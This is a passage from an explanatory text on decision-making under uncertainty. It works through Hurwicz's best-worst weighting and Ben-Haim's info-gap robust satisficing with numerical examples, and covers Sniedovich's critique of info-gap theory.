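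A supporter of the rule can reply that an expected-utility maximiser also needs to know which choices lie ahead, and that she buys the first ticket only because she has settled on a single probability she may not be able to defend. The two sides disagree about whether a person should always be willing to settle on one, as Savage's axioms require, or may refuse, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's permit.

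### Hurwicz's weighting of best and worst

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule between maximin and its optimistic opposite, which judges each option by its best outcome. The user picks a number α between 0 and 1 and gives each option the score

α × (best outcome) + (1 − α) × (worst outcome).

Maximin is the case where α is 0. In the example with A and B, A scores 300α − 200 and B scores 30 + 10α, so A wins if α is above about 0.79. Choosing α makes the user's optimism explicit, and when α is above 0, a large enough gain can outweigh a slightly worse minimum.

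But Hurwicz's rule ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. Suppose there are a thousand states. Option X pays 100 in one of them and nothing in the rest, and option Y pays nothing in one and 99 in the rest. Both have a worst outcome of 0, and X's best outcome is higher, so the rule prefers X for every α above 0. Almost anyone would prefer Y unless they had strong evidence for the one state in which X pays.

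The rule can also penalise hedging. Suppose one option yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and another does the reverse. Each scores α, while an equal mixture yields ½ in both states and scores ½. A user with α above ½ therefore rejects the mixture, although it removes all the uncertainty and has the same expected value if the states are equally likely. Because α does not represent a belief about any particular state, evidence about which states are likely does not help the user set it.

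### Robust satisficing

Yakov Ben-Haim, who gave the short proof of the optimiser's curse, developed another intermediate method called info-gap theory. The user states a result that would be good enough and a best estimate of the uncertain quantity. She then works out how far the estimate could be wrong before each option might fall short, and picks the option that tolerates the largest error. Ben-Haim calls this robust satisficing. She doesn't have to fix the size of the uncertainty set in advance, as she would in most robust optimisation, including the versions with a budget of uncertainty.

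Suppose the designer estimates the probability p of the bad state to be 0.1. A's expected value is 100 − 300p and B's is 40 − 10p.

| Required expected value | Highest p that A tolerates | Highest p that B tolerates | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.13 | Never meets it | A |
| 39 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A |
| 35 | 0.22 | 0.50 | B |
| 30 | 0.23 | 1 | B |

The choice switches from A to B when the requirement falls below about 37.9. The method is useful if the requirement is real, such as the income needed to repay a loan. If the designer simply wants as much as possible, she has to choose a target herself, and the choice between A and B depends on that target.

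The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a longtime critic of info-gap theory, argues that it is not a new alternative to maximin. Suppose a designer chooses both an option and an error size, and each pair is judged by its worst case within that error. If the payoff is the error size when the option still meets the requirement, and minus infinity otherwise, the maximin solution is the info-gap choice. The mathematics is correct. Ben-Haim replies that the two methods require different information, since a user may know the worst result she could accept without knowing the worst that could happen. That is a practical advantage, but info-gap still relies on worst-case reasoning.

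Sniedovich's more serious objection is that info-gap theory judges an option by how far the truth can be from a single estimate before the option fails. Its supporters recommend it for severe uncertainty, when that estimate may be little better than a guess. Suppose an unknown quantity could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 and the estimate is 10. One option fails only between 12 and 13, so it tolerates an error of 2. Another works only between 5 and 15, so it tolerates an error of 5. Info-gap theory therefore selects the second option, although it fails across 99% of the range.

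If the estimate is reliable to within a few units, the second option is the right choice. Control engineers use the same idea when they require a gain margin, since they have usually measured the machine and expect only moderate errors. Long-range energy planning is a harder case. Palmer and colleagues shortlisted info-gap theory because it needs no probabilities, but ranked it below robust Bayesian analysis and least worst regret. They warned that it could lead to poor decisions if the data were inaccurate, which is when a planner would most want a robust method.
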